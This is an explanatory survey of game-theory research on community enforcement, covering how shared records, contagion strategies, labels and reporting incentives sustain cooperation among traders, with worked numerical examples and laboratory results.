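# Community enforcement through shared records, from medieval traders to online platforms and AI agents

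## What is community enforcement, and what does a shared record add?

Community enforcement occurs when a party's future partners punish it for misconduct that harmed someone else. Economists also call this multilateral punishment, and have looked for it in medieval trade, informal lending, credit reporting and online marketplaces. In each setting, people deal with near-strangers, and courts are far away, slow or not worth the expense. Community enforcement usually depends on future partners learning of the misconduct. A shared record is any information about a party's past conduct that prospective partners can consult, such as letters between merchants, a credit file or a page of ratings.

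A cloth merchant inspects a sample at a fair, pays, and waits a month for the rest. The bales that arrive are worse than the sample. The seller lives three weeks' ride away and will not be back. The buyer can resolve never to deal with him again, but the seller loses nothing, because he expected no more business from this buyer. Unless a court can reach the seller, only the people he still hopes to trade with can punish him by refusing to deal with him, and none of them lost money on the cloth.

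Under bilateral enforcement, only the victim punishes a cheater, by ending or worsening their relationship. Community enforcement, as Ali and Miller (2016) explain in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, adds the threat that if Ann cheats Bob, her other partners will punish her too. In ostracism, everyone shuns Ann, and the innocent keep cooperating with one another. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gave an early formal treatment of community enforcement among people who keep changing partners. Such changes are often seen in practice. On eBay, for example, 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months, according to figures reported in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003).

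### How patient must an honest trader be?

The standard model of a single trade is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting (cheating) always pays more, though both players do better if both cooperate. In the notation of Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, one trader's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trader cooperates | 1 | −ℓ |
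| Trader defects | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the defection gain, the extra payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, and ℓ is the loss from being the one cheated. Both are positive, so defecting gives a higher payoff whether the partner cooperates (1 + g rather than 1) or defects (0 rather than −ℓ). A further restriction, g < 1 + ℓ, makes steady cooperation better than taking turns at cheating each other. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the two play once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

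Repetition changes this if the players care about the future. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. In any such game, there is a minimum payoff below which the others cannot push a player. According to the folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, almost any outcome that gives every player more than this minimum can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough and all see what everyone does. Honest trade is one such outcome, but permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, at any level of patience, so the theorem shows only that honesty is possible.

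How much patience does honesty take? Suppose that one act of cheating ends all future cooperation. A trader who stays honest earns 1 in every period, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A trader who cheats earns 1 + g now and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

With g = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3, so a trader who values the next period at least a third as much as this one will stay honest.

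Regular partners easily satisfy this condition. But under bilateral punishment, the "next period" means the next meeting with the same partner. If δ is 0.95 per period and a pair meets every 20 periods, the weight on their next meeting is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which just clears the threshold. If they meet every 40 periods, the weight is 0.13, and each does better by cheating. A record that every partner sees brings the weight back to 0.95, because a cheat faces the consequences in the next period, whoever he meets.

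| Who withdraws cooperation | Effective discount factor | Largest g that this deters |
|---|---|---|
| The victim, met every 20 periods | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| The victim, met every 40 periods | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Every partner, from the next period on | 0.95 | 19 |

The last column shows the same condition solved for g. At this level of patience, the record raises the temptation that traders can resist to more than a hundred times the level for the pair that meets every 40 periods.

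The same reasoning explains why bilateral punishment suits small groups. If N traders are paired at random each period, any two of them meet once every N − 1 periods on average. With δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5, bilateral punishment then keeps people honest in a community of up to 38 traders, but no more. When everyone sees all conduct, the threshold does not depend on N. Wolitzky points out that there is then no obvious reason for cooperation to be harder in a large group, but adds that full visibility becomes a more extreme assumption as the group grows. Size therefore makes cooperation harder by limiting what traders know about each other's conduct.

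Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove a blunt version of this. In their model no two traders ever meet twice, nobody knows how a partner behaved before, and no trader's conduct can affect his future partners even indirectly. The only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat at every opportunity. (Under other patterns of meeting, strangers can sometimes keep one another honest with no record at all, as Kandori showed.)

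### Discipline and sorting

The seller of the bad cloth may have been incompetent rather than dishonest. Future buyers would still want to know, but for a different reason. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) separates the two problems with the example of a company hiring a consultant. The company may not know how hard the consultant works, a problem called hidden action, or moral hazard. Or it may not know how skilled the consultant is, a problem called hidden information, or adverse selection.

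A shared record can help with two problems. The first is moral hazard, where every seller could do good work but may choose not to. The record gives sellers a reason to do it, because buyers will leave them otherwise. The second is adverse selection, where sellers differ in ability and can't change it. There is nothing to deter in this case, but buyers can use past results to estimate future ones. Most real records help with both problems to some degree. The difference matters when a seller is about to retire, because his record can still help a buyer judge his skill but no longer gives him a reason to make an effort.

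The two jobs can also interfere with each other. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who interact exactly twice, once when young and once when old, each time with a stranger from the other generation. The only record is a mark that a young person gets for cheating a partner who cooperated, and only their next partner sees it. Some people are honest by character and cooperate with anyone unmarked but defect on anyone with a mark. The rest are strategic. They always cheat when old, since no one will deal with them again, but they may cooperate when young to avoid a mark.

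If 60% of people are honest by character and g = 2, the formulas give two stable outcomes. In one, every strategic newcomer cooperates when the older partner's record is clean. A clean record then gives no information about character, because its holder is honest with probability 0.6, the same as anyone else. In the other, no strategic newcomer cooperates, and those who cheat an honest partner get marked. A clean record then raises the probability of honesty to 0.79, so the record is a better guide to character when it fails to deter cheating. Expectations decide which outcome prevails. If people expect more than about 24% of strategic newcomers to cooperate, best responses lead to full cooperation, and below that share they lead to none.

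### What people have to do to make a record work

Enforcement through a shared record requires somebody to identify the party, observe the act, report it, consult the record before dealing, and carry out the punishment. Milgrom and colleagues stress that most of these steps can leave the person who takes them worse off. Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, adds that someone must verify the information and preserve it for as long as the punishment lasts.

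Identification fails if a cheat can come back under a new name. Wolitzky notes that an online trader who can do this never ends up worse off than a newcomer, which limits how severe any punishment can be.

Observation is hard because outsiders may see that two traders are quarrelling without knowing who is in the right. The cloth may have been bad, or the buyer may be lying to get his money back. Compensating the accuser encourages both true and false reports. Dixit expects few false accusations where accusers gain nothing by them, and so prefers exclusion, or fines paid to third parties. But an honest victim who expects no compensation has little reason to spend time and money proving the case, since, as Milgrom and colleagues observe, his loss is already sunk.

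Ali and Miller's main finding is that a victim may prefer to stay silent even when reporting takes no time or trouble. In their model, Ann, Bob and Carol each have a lasting partnership with the other two, and each pair meets at random times, at an average rate λ. At a meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². If both make the effort, each nets a; a partner who shirks while the other works gets a + a². Bilateral punishment supports effort up to λ/r, where r is the rate at which they discount the future. If everyone had to reveal everything, permanent ostracism would support twice as much effort, because a cheat would lose two partners instead of one.

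Now suppose they can choose what to reveal, and Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, they both ostracize Ann permanently. Bob and Carol then have only their own relationship to lose, so their cooperation falls back to λ/r. If Bob keeps quiet, Carol keeps working at the higher level and Bob can shirk on her. He does better by keeping quiet whenever that level exceeds λ/r. Permanent ostracism therefore supports no more cooperation than bilateral punishment alone.

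Forgiveness fixes this problem. If Ann will eventually be back, Bob has her future cooperation to look forward to, and cheating Carol would only delay it, since he would then need forgiveness himself. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism does strictly better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the society is large enough. The problem arises only when records rely on victims' testimony; a system that logs every delivery automatically does not need Bob's testimony. Ali and Miller (2020), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, also find that when both sides of a trade can gain by cheating, truthful reporting is in traders' interest only if the volume of trade is low. When only one side can gain by cheating, the need for truthful reports does not limit the volume, so it helps to have one side move first, for instance by paying in advance.

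Traders also have to read the record. In a community where everyone is honest, checking never turns anything up, so each trader is tempted to skip it and rely on others' checks. Milgrom and colleagues call keeping informed a public good for this reason. In the worked example, suppose every act of cheating reaches the record but only a share p of partners check it. A trader who already has a permanent mark may as well cheat everyone who doesn't check, so honesty requires δp ≥ g/(1 + g). With δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5, at least 35% of partners must check. If instead everybody reads the record but it captures each act of cheating only with probability q, the condition is q ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ, and a q of less than 3% is enough. So as long as marks are permanent and never mistaken, unrecorded cheating threatens honesty much less than partners' failure to check.

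Finally, the next merchant must be willing to punish the cheat, even though he was not cheated himself and may expect a good profit from trading with him. If the record sorts good risks from bad, he avoids the cheat for his own sake. If it only disciplines traders, he needs another motive. In the prisoner's dilemma he has one, because punishing means defecting, and defecting earns him more than cooperating. Boycotting a profitable trade means giving up the profit, so Milgrom and colleagues rely on a second layer of threats, in which a merchant who fails to punish becomes a target himself.

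They check that merchants can have an incentive to follow such a system. Under their rule, a merchant in good standing defects on a partner who broke the rule in the previous period. The offender has to cooperate and take the loss, which restores his good standing. In the notation used here, the rule is an equilibrium if δ is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ), which makes the offender willing to accept his punishment, and at least g/(1 + ℓ), which makes the original offence unprofitable. With δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5, both conditions hold for any ℓ up to 19.

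Dixit finds it somewhat unsatisfactory to say that traders punish cheats because others would punish them if they didn't, and that those others act under the same threat. He puts more weight on experiments in which people punish antisocial behaviour at their own expense, and on the social ties within small trading groups. That seems right for a village or a guild, but much less reassuring for a market of strangers. Punishing traders who fail to punish also requires a more informative record, because a trader who reads only that a merchant defected last month cannot tell whether he was swindling an honest partner or punishing a cheat.

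## Can strangers sustain cooperation with no record at all?

Milgrom, North and Weingast's traders always cheated because a trader's actions could not affect how others treated him later. In a closed population they can, even if nobody knows anybody's name. Kandori proved that a community can sustain cooperation when its members know only their own experience.

His model has a fixed, even number of players. In each period they are paired at random, with every pairing equally likely, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma. Matching is anonymous, so players see what their current partner does but not who the partner is. They also learn nothing about the other pairs. Players cannot boycott a cheat because they cannot identify one, but they can stop cooperating with everyone.

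Under the contagion strategy, a player cooperates as long as all her encounters so far have ended in mutual cooperation. After the first defection, whether her partner's or her own, she defects against everyone permanently. Her later partners then do the same, so defection spreads and eventually reaches the people the original cheat meets. The cheat gains g once and then runs out of partners who cooperate.

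### One cheat among eight players

Suppose that eight players have always cooperated, and in period 1 Ann cheats Bob. Both defect in period 2. There is a 1 in 7 chance that they meet each other again, in which case defection doesn't spread. Otherwise each infects a new partner, and four players defect in period 3. Eight players can be paired in 105 ways. In 24 of these, all four defectors meet cooperators, so all eight players are infected. In 72, two more players are infected, and in the remaining 9, no one else is.

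Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, reproduce Kandori's general formula for these odds. For eight players it gives:

| Period | Average number defecting | Chance that all eight defect | Ann's chance of meeting a cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 86% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 0% | 61% |
| 4 | 5.9 | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 7.4 | 74% | 8% |
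| 6 | 7.9 | 94% | 2% |

With δ = 0.95, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 20. Ann gets 1 + g each time she meets a cooperator, and the discounted number of such meetings is about 2.7. She therefore gains by cheating only if 2.7 × (1 + g) exceeds 20, which requires a g above 6.4. If the eight could recognise one another but relied on bilateral punishment, cooperation would hold only up to a g of 2.7. With a record that everyone sees, the limit would be 19. So in a group this small, contagion among strangers deters cheating more strongly than bilateral punishment among people who recognise one another. But one cheat ends cooperation for everyone, including the six people who had nothing to do with it.

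### Why would a victim pass it on?

The threat deters Ann only if Bob will carry it out, and he may not want to. In period 2 he knows that at most one other player is defecting. If he defects too, he gains g from a cooperator, or avoids the loss ℓ if he meets Ann again. But he also creates another defector and hastens a collapse that will hurt him too. He could slow it by cooperating a little longer.

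In the eight-player example with g = 0.5, Bob is willing to defect only if ℓ is at least 0.30. If g is 0.1, ℓ has to be at least 1.8. A smaller temptation makes the first cheat easier to deter, but it also makes punishment harder to motivate, because players punish by defecting and gain less from doing so. Patience has the same two effects. As δ approaches 1, the smallest ℓ that works for g = 0.5 rises from 0.30 to 0.64, since a patient Bob cares more about the cooperation he would destroy.

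Under Kandori's theorem, therefore, contagion is a sequential equilibrium for any g and any population size if both δ and ℓ are large enough. In a sequential equilibrium, players still do best by following their strategy after something has gone wrong. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) objects that the required ℓ becomes implausibly large as the population grows, and that a single defection destroys all cooperation.

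Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, dealt with both problems by making the punishment milder. At the end of each period all players see the same random number, such as a lottery result, and some numbers signal an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Ellison makes amnesties just frequent enough that a player who has seen no cheating is barely willing to cooperate. A victim then strictly prefers to defect, because each additional defector does less harm than the one before. Some of the players he causes to defect would have been led to it by someone else anyway. With eight players, δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5, the chance of an amnesty has to be about 31% per period, and then any positive ℓ is enough.

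He next showed that patient players can do without the lottery. They treat the sequence of periods as several separate games, played in rotation. With eight such games, a defection in period 1 affects behaviour only in periods 9, 17, 25 and so on. The weight players put on the next period of the same game falls from 0.95 to 0.95⁸, or 0.66, just above the 0.65 needed to deter the first cheat in this example. Wolitzky calls the realism of such strategies debatable, and it is hard to imagine merchants keeping track of eight separate games.

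Amnesties also make contagion less fragile. An accidental defection interrupts cooperation for a limited time instead of ending it permanently, so patient players cooperate nearly all the time if accidents are rare enough. In a larger population, each member's accidents must be rarer, because a slip by any member can set off another collapse.

### When punishing costs the punisher

Contagion is harder to start when a punisher has to give up a good trade. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study a game in which sellers choose high or low effort and buyers choose an expensive or a cheap product. The expensive product is worth 2 to the buyer if the seller chose high effort and −1 if the seller chose low effort. The cheap product is worth 1 with high effort and 0 with low effort. Sellers always earn more by choosing low effort.

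Suppose there are eight buyers and eight sellers, and a seller cheats one buyer in the first period. She infers that the other seven sellers are still honest. She can expect 1.625 if she trusts her next seller, but only 0.875 if she punishes by buying the cheap product. Punishing costs her money now and spreads distrust that will cost her more later. She will not punish, however patient she is, so ordinary contagion cannot sustain honest trade in this game.

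Deb and González-Díaz's solution is to delay the punishment. Trade begins with a long trust-building phase in which a cheated buyer keeps buying as if nothing had happened. In a shorter second phase, sellers shirk and buyers put up with it. Everyone trades honestly from then on. A buyer who met a cheat in the first phase starts punishing when the second begins. By then she assumes that the cheating started in period 1 and that the culprit, who had nothing left to lose, has kept cheating and met nearly every other buyer. If they are all about to stop trusting sellers, she may as well stop too. The second phase also covers the unlikely case in which one buyer has met the same cheat every time and knows that nobody else has noticed.

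With these strategies, patient traders earn nearly as much as they would if everyone were always honest, provided the population is not too small. But the strategies require everyone to agree on when each phase occurs and to hold the same belief about when an unseen offence took place.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky went further in 2020 and proved a full folk theorem for anonymous random matching, which Wolitzky describes in his survey. Their construction can tailor incentives to individuals even though players can't identify one another. For example, the strategies might require one particular player to defect for a long block of periods while all the others cooperate. If someone else also defects, there are two defectors instead of one, and over enough periods the others can detect the difference statistically.

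### Large populations and a few bad apples

The number of infected players can at most double each period, so defection takes at least ten periods to reach a thousand people and twenty to reach a million. For any fixed discount factor δ below 1, the collapse comes too late in a large enough population to deter the first defector.

That limit is surprisingly high, though, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the population. With δ = 0.95 and g = 0.5, where bilateral punishment fails above 38 traders, the calculation used for the eight-player case implies that contagion would still deter the first cheat in a population of three million. Wolitzky expects readers to find such results too good to be true. Nobody thinks that people in a large city deal honestly because they each fear setting off a general collapse of cooperation.

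The weak point is the assumption that all three million players are rational and follow the plan. Ellison warned that contagion would not support cooperation if a single "crazy" player always defected. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove a much stronger result that covers every possible strategy. If each player has a small, independent chance of being a bad type who defects in every period, then rational players in a large anonymous population defect almost all the time in every equilibrium, no matter how patient they are.

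If a rational player defects forever, everyone else sees exactly what they would see if the population contained one more bad type. In a large population, 101 bad types are almost as likely as 100, so on average his switch to defection hardly changes how the others behave. They would therefore treat him nearly the same whether he defected forever or followed his equilibrium strategy. But a defector earns more than a cooperator from any given partner, so the equilibrium strategy can earn as much as permanent defection only if it also defects nearly always.

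With g and ℓ both equal to 0.5 and 1% of players bad, their bound implies that rational players cooperate at most about 20% of the time in a population of 10,000 and 2% in a population of a million. In a village of 100, where the expected number of bad types is one, the bound is too loose to rule out any level of cooperation. So the theorem is a result about large groups. In an earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) suggest that communities might avoid this limit by splitting into smaller ones, though they would lose some gains from trade.

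Ellison's amnesties return the whole population to cooperation after an accidental defection, but they do not help when some players are bad types, who go on defecting through every amnesty. Players who keep meeting defectors have less and less reason to believe that the next amnesty will be any different.

If players can recognise one another, they can fall back on bilateral punishment. But in a population too large for that, Wolitzky reports, cooperation again fails in every equilibrium if there are bad types and players have only their own experience to go on. Each period, a player learns only whether the current partner cooperated, so keeping track of N people takes roughly N periods. By then, the punishment is too distant to matter. A few extra reports each period about randomly chosen players do not change this.

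Gossip can help sustain cooperation in a large population. If partners can talk before they play, each can pass on an opinion of everyone else, so the amount of information grows with the number of people to watch. The patience that cooperation requires then depends only on the logarithm of the population size, N. Wolitzky concludes that large communities need sanctions aimed at particular people, backed by extensive information and communication. However, Ali and Miller showed that victims may prefer to keep quiet. Players may also need less information if it arrives at the right time. Wolitzky notes that cooperation can sometimes survive even in an infinite population when players learn what their next partner did last time.

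### What people do in the laboratory

Cooperation and universal defection can both be equilibria in Kandori's model, so we need experiments to find out which one real people reach.

Duffy and Ochs ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 30 cents and the cooperator nothing. In the notation used here, g and ℓ were both 1. After every round the game continued with probability 0.9, which serves as the discount factor. Under these conditions contagion is an equilibrium in groups of any even size up to 30. Some students kept the same partner for a whole game, while others got a new anonymous partner every round.

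| Average cooperation | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the session, groups of 14 | 48% | 43% |
| All rounds, groups of 14 | 55% | 7.5% |
| Second half of the session, groups of 14 | 63% | 4.5% |
| All rounds, groups of 6 | 51% | 15% |

Students with fixed partners and students with random partners cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose with fixed partners and fell with random ones. When the experimenters switched a group from fixed to random partners, cooperation collapsed at once, and it recovered just as quickly when they switched a group the other way. Smaller groups did not cooperate significantly more, although defection would have spread back to the first defector much sooner in them.

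A player using a contagion strategy cooperates at the start of each new game and defects after the first bad encounter. Low cooperation therefore does not prove that nobody used the strategy, because more than half of the students defected in the first round and bad encounters came quickly. Opening moves are better evidence. With random partners, only a few students kept opening with cooperation, and they gradually stopped.

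Most players said they would cooperate if enough others did, but their groups never reached that level of cooperation. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 students how many of the other 13 in their group would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves. Fourteen said they would never cooperate. The other 28 named a number, with a median of eight.

Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, removed that doubt about other people by placing each human subject in a population with 11 computer players and telling them that the computers would follow the contagion strategy. The continuation probability was 0.75 and the gain from defecting was 0.5. Twelve subjects played in randomly drawn pairs, where in theory contagion can deter a gain of at most 0.40. Ten played a version of the dilemma for groups of six, where defection spreads faster and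 the limit is 0.65. A player maximizing their own payoff should therefore defect in pairs and cooperate in groups of six. Subjects cooperated 36% of the time in pairs and 80% of the time in groups of six, where the rate rose to 87% in the second half of the session. In the groups of six, 92% of subjects' choices matched the contagion strategy.

The samples are small, but the results differ sharply from those of the Pittsburgh students. People seem to understand the threat of contagion and respond to it when they are sure that others will carry it out. They can't be sure of this among human strangers, and nothing in Kandori's model provides that assurance.

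In *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) found that anonymous groups could sustain cooperation, and that some forms of monitoring and punishment raised it significantly. Most subjects punished selectively, which is closer to Wolitzky's personalised sanctions, rather than relying on contagion by defecting on everyone.

Duffy and Ochs also gave some of their randomly matched students information about their partners. In some sessions, each student saw the average payoff from the partner's previous encounter. Students could tell from this whether anyone had defected in that encounter, but not always who. Cooperation averaged 18%, significantly higher than the 7.5% average when students saw nothing. In other sessions, each student saw what the partner had done in the previous round, a nearly minimal record. Cooperation averaged 17%, but there were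 only three such sessions, ranging from 9% to 28%, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

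## What must a record say about past encounters?

The students in Duffy and Ochs's experiment who saw only a partner's last action could not tell a cheat from someone who had punished one. Suppose that Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan start with clean records, and that everyone means to cooperate with honest partners and defect on cheats. They then have three meetings:

1. Ann meets Bob and defects while he cooperates.
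2. Carol meets Ann, reads that she defected, and defects to punish her. Ann expects this and defects too.
3. Dan meets Carol and reads that she defected.

| | Record of own action only | Record of both actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, after meeting Bob | Defected | Defected on a cooperator |
| Carol, after meeting Ann | Defected | Defected on a defector |

With the shorter record, Dan has no good way to treat Carol. If he punishes her, his own record will show a defection and the next person will punish him. Carol, foreseeing her own punishment, might have let Ann off. If Dan ignores Carol's defection, he has to ignore Ann's as well, and cheating goes unpunished. The longer record solves this problem by showing who defected first.

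### Labels that follow a rule

A community can also record a label for each member, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, instead of the member's history. In the paper that introduced contagion, Kandori proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label and the labels change by a systematic rule. Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1995) proved a similar result for very large populations, using labels they called status levels. Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, describe the common procedure. Two partners see each other's labels before they act, and their current labels and actions determine their next labels. They need no information about the rest of the population.

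*Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007) gives a numerical version of the rule. Everyone starts at 0, which means good standing. Anyone who breaks the rule moves to some number T, which falls by one in each period of compliance. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people at 0 cooperate. If their numbers differ, the person with the higher number must cooperate while the other defects. If they share a number above 0, both defect.

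Under this rule, Ann goes to T for cheating Bob. When she meets Carol, she has to cooperate and accept the loss while Carol defects. Carol stays at 0 because the rule required her to defect, and she would have gone to T herself if she had spared Ann. Two labels are enough if a guilty person who accepts punishment returns to good standing with a fixed probability each period. Dal Bó gives the example of a surfing camp where the worst "wave hog" of the day had to wear a bright pink jersey the next day, and anyone could cut in on the wearer.

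A community can use labels to enforce whatever rule it has adopted, fair or not. In an example from Dal Bó, one "king" and three "serfs" play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner loses 3. The king always defects and the serfs always cooperate, because any disobedience would lead everyone to defect. The king gets 4 per period and the serfs average 1/3, yet nobody gains by deviating if the discount factor is above 0.9. Dal Bó proves that labels can support outcomes this unequal.

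They also require a lot of information. To label Carol correctly, someone has to know what Ann's label was when the two met. That label depended on Bob's label when Ann cheated him, and so on back. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, doubt that many societies have such information. A central registry could store everyone's current label, so it would not need to trace the chain. Ahn and Suominen suggest that medieval judges and credit bureaus could do this.

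### How much context is enough?

The same three economists worked out what a record must contain if no registry assigns labels. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, model an effectively infinite population. Players meet at random and survive each period with probability γ, and newcomers with blank records replace those who leave. Partners see each other's records and nothing else. A record system consists of a set of possible records and a rule for updating them, which may make errors. The paper classifies systems by what the update can depend on, besides the player's existing record:

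| Record system | What the update can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | The player's own action | A list of a seller's good and bad deliveries |
| Second-order | Also the partner's action | A list of what both sides did in each deal |
| Interdependent | Also the partner's record | Kandori's labels |

The paper treats eBay's ratings as first-order because users cannot see how a trader's past partners behaved. Airbnb users can look up the feedback a person left about past partners, which is a form of second-order information.

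Second-order records are enough. In the proof, each player is in either good or bad standing. Two players cooperate if both are in good standing and defect otherwise. A player in good standing keeps it as long as each recorded outcome is mutual cooperation or mutual defection. A player in bad standing regains good standing after M recorded outcomes of mutual defection. Carol can therefore punish Ann without losing her good standing, but she would lose it by cheating Dan.

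Taken literally, the rule also downgrades Bob, because he cooperated while Ann defected. This downgrade is unnecessary in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects a partner to defect already does better by defecting. The rule also covers other games, including ones where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and players need a reason to do it.

Because of noise, even honest players sometimes fall into bad standing. M has to be large enough to deter cheating but small enough that few players are in bad standing at any time. Clark and colleagues prove that both are possible if lives are long enough and errors rare enough, and that the share of players taking the desired action then approaches 100%. The result holds for any action that, when both players take it, gives them more than the worst payoff others can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation meets this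 condition for every g and ℓ.

The result depends on how offenders behave while others punish them. Under Dal Bó's rule, Ann atones by cooperating while Carol defects. Carol's second-order record then shows that she defected on a cooperator, just as Ann's did after Ann cheated Bob, so the record can't be used to distinguish punishment from cheating. A community that wants offenders to atone this way therefore needs interdependent records. Clark and colleagues avoid the problem by having offenders defect while they are punished, so that their own actions reveal their standing.

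### When a record of one's own actions is enough

First-order records are easier to collect, but they can support cooperation only in some prisoner's dilemmas. Let x be the amount Carol loses in future from having one more defection on her record. She cooperates with an honest partner only if x is greater than g, the gain from cheating. She defects against a cheat only if x is less than ℓ, the loss she would take by cooperating. Her record shows the same entry whichever partner she defects against, so x is the same in both cases and must lie between g and ℓ. This is possible only if g is less than ℓ.

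When ℓ = 1, a penalty of 0.7 works if g = 0.5, but no penalty works if g = 1.5, because any penalty that stops Carol from cheating honest partners also makes her cooperate with cheats to protect her record. When g is at least as large as ℓ, the only strict equilibrium (one in which every player strictly prefers to follow the plan) is for everyone to defect.

In the favourable case, g < ℓ, defecting is more attractive when the partner defects too, which economists call strategic complementarity. Clark and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less risky for each animal if the others join in. Exchanging gifts is the borderline case, g = ℓ, if a gift costs the giver c whatever the other person does.

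With noise, cooperation requires more than complementarity. The 2021 paper also rules out equilibria in which a pair accepts one outcome when both would do better under another self-enforcing one. Under this restriction, first-order records can support nearly full cooperation if g < ℓ and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g². If neither of the last two conditions holds, everyone defects.

Punishing a defector also damages the punisher's own record. Suppose a share μ of players are conditional cooperators, who cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, and the rest always defect. A conditional cooperator with the best possible record earns μ per period, but in a share 1 − μ of her meetings she punishes someone and loses x in reputation. She must still do at least as well as the average player, who earns μ², so x can be at most μ. But x must also exceed g, the gain from defecting against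 a cooperator. Since μ can't exceed 1, the system fails if g is 1 or more.

Larger temptations require what the paper calls supercooperators, players whose records lead them to cooperate with everyone, including known defectors. In the proof, these players are one recorded defection away from permanent disgrace, and they have so much to lose that they accept the loss ℓ rather than risk another mark. Because they hold back, players become permanent defectors more slowly, which leaves more conditional cooperators. But supercooperators are easy to exploit, and if there are too many of them, always cheating yields a higher payoff than playing honestly. With g = 1.5 and ℓ = 4, the paper's inequalities require them to make up between a third and 40% of the population. It is hard to picture a real community that works this way, and the result is better read as showing how hard it is for a first-order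 record to sustain cooperation when temptation is high.

Merchants who can boycott cheats need a much simpler record than players who can punish only by cheating back. Suppose either player can end an encounter, leaving both with less than they would get from cooperating. Nobody is tempted to walk away from an honest partner, so the record only has to show who cheated, not whether an exit was justified. Clark and colleagues prove that first-order records then support cooperation. They also find that efficient trade is always possible when only one side can gain by cheating, as with a seller who chooses quality.

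### Why the results for simple records differ

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, showed that a large community can cooperate even with first-order records, where players see only their partners' past actions. According to Celiktemur's summary in *Micro Theory Reading Group* (2011), cooperation in a strict equilibrium still requires g < ℓ, but an equilibrium in which players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting works for any g and ℓ.

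*Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the method with two fixed partners. If Ann defects while Bob is cooperating, he stops cooperating with a probability chosen so that her expected future loss equals her gain g from defecting. If she cooperates while he is defecting, he resumes cooperating with a probability chosen so that her expected future gain equals her loss ℓ from cooperating. With δ = 0.95, g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, these probabilities are about 2.6% and 5.3%. Ann is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so she is willing to use the same probabilities to keep Bob indifferent.

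That willingness is fragile. Wolitzky points out that if players have slight preferences that vary from day to day, an indifferent player should act on those preferences rather than on her partner's history. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, notes that Takahashi's result also fails if looking up a partner's record costs even a tiny amount, because an indifferent player has no reason to pay for information that can't improve her payoff.

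Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, test such equilibria by adding a few committed players, who follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. These players break both contagion and Takahashi's indifferent equilibria. Before each encounter in their model, a player sees a random sample of the partner's past actions. If g > ℓ, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives. If g < ℓ and the sample contains at least two actions, cooperation survives when players cooperate after seeing no defections, defect after seeing two or more, and sometimes defect after seeing one.

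They also vary what the sample shows. The table applies their conditions to two examples, with at least two past encounters in the sample:

| What a player sees of the partner's past | Condition for cooperation | g = 0.6, ℓ = 0.5 | g = 1.8, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions | g < ℓ | No | Yes |
| Both sides' actions | g < (ℓ + 1)/2 | Yes | No |
| The partner's actions, only where the other side cooperated | None | Yes | Yes |

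Context makes cooperation possible in the first example but destroys it in the second. In the second, future partners must defect more than half the time after seeing a defection to deter cheating. Most defections against cooperators then come from ordinary players who had seen something bad about their partner, so such a defection is weak evidence of bad character. A defection against a defector is a stronger sign that the player will defect again, so players treat punishers more harshly than cheats. Hiding how players treated defectors removes this problem because punishment then doesn't appear on the punisher's record. Some AI agents have also done worse with richer histories.

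The apparent conflict with the 2021 theorem that second-order records always suffice comes from a difference in what players know. In the 2021 model, players see each other's full histories and can work out everyone's standing from a shared rule, while Heller and Mohlin's players have a few anecdotes and must guess what a partner will do next.

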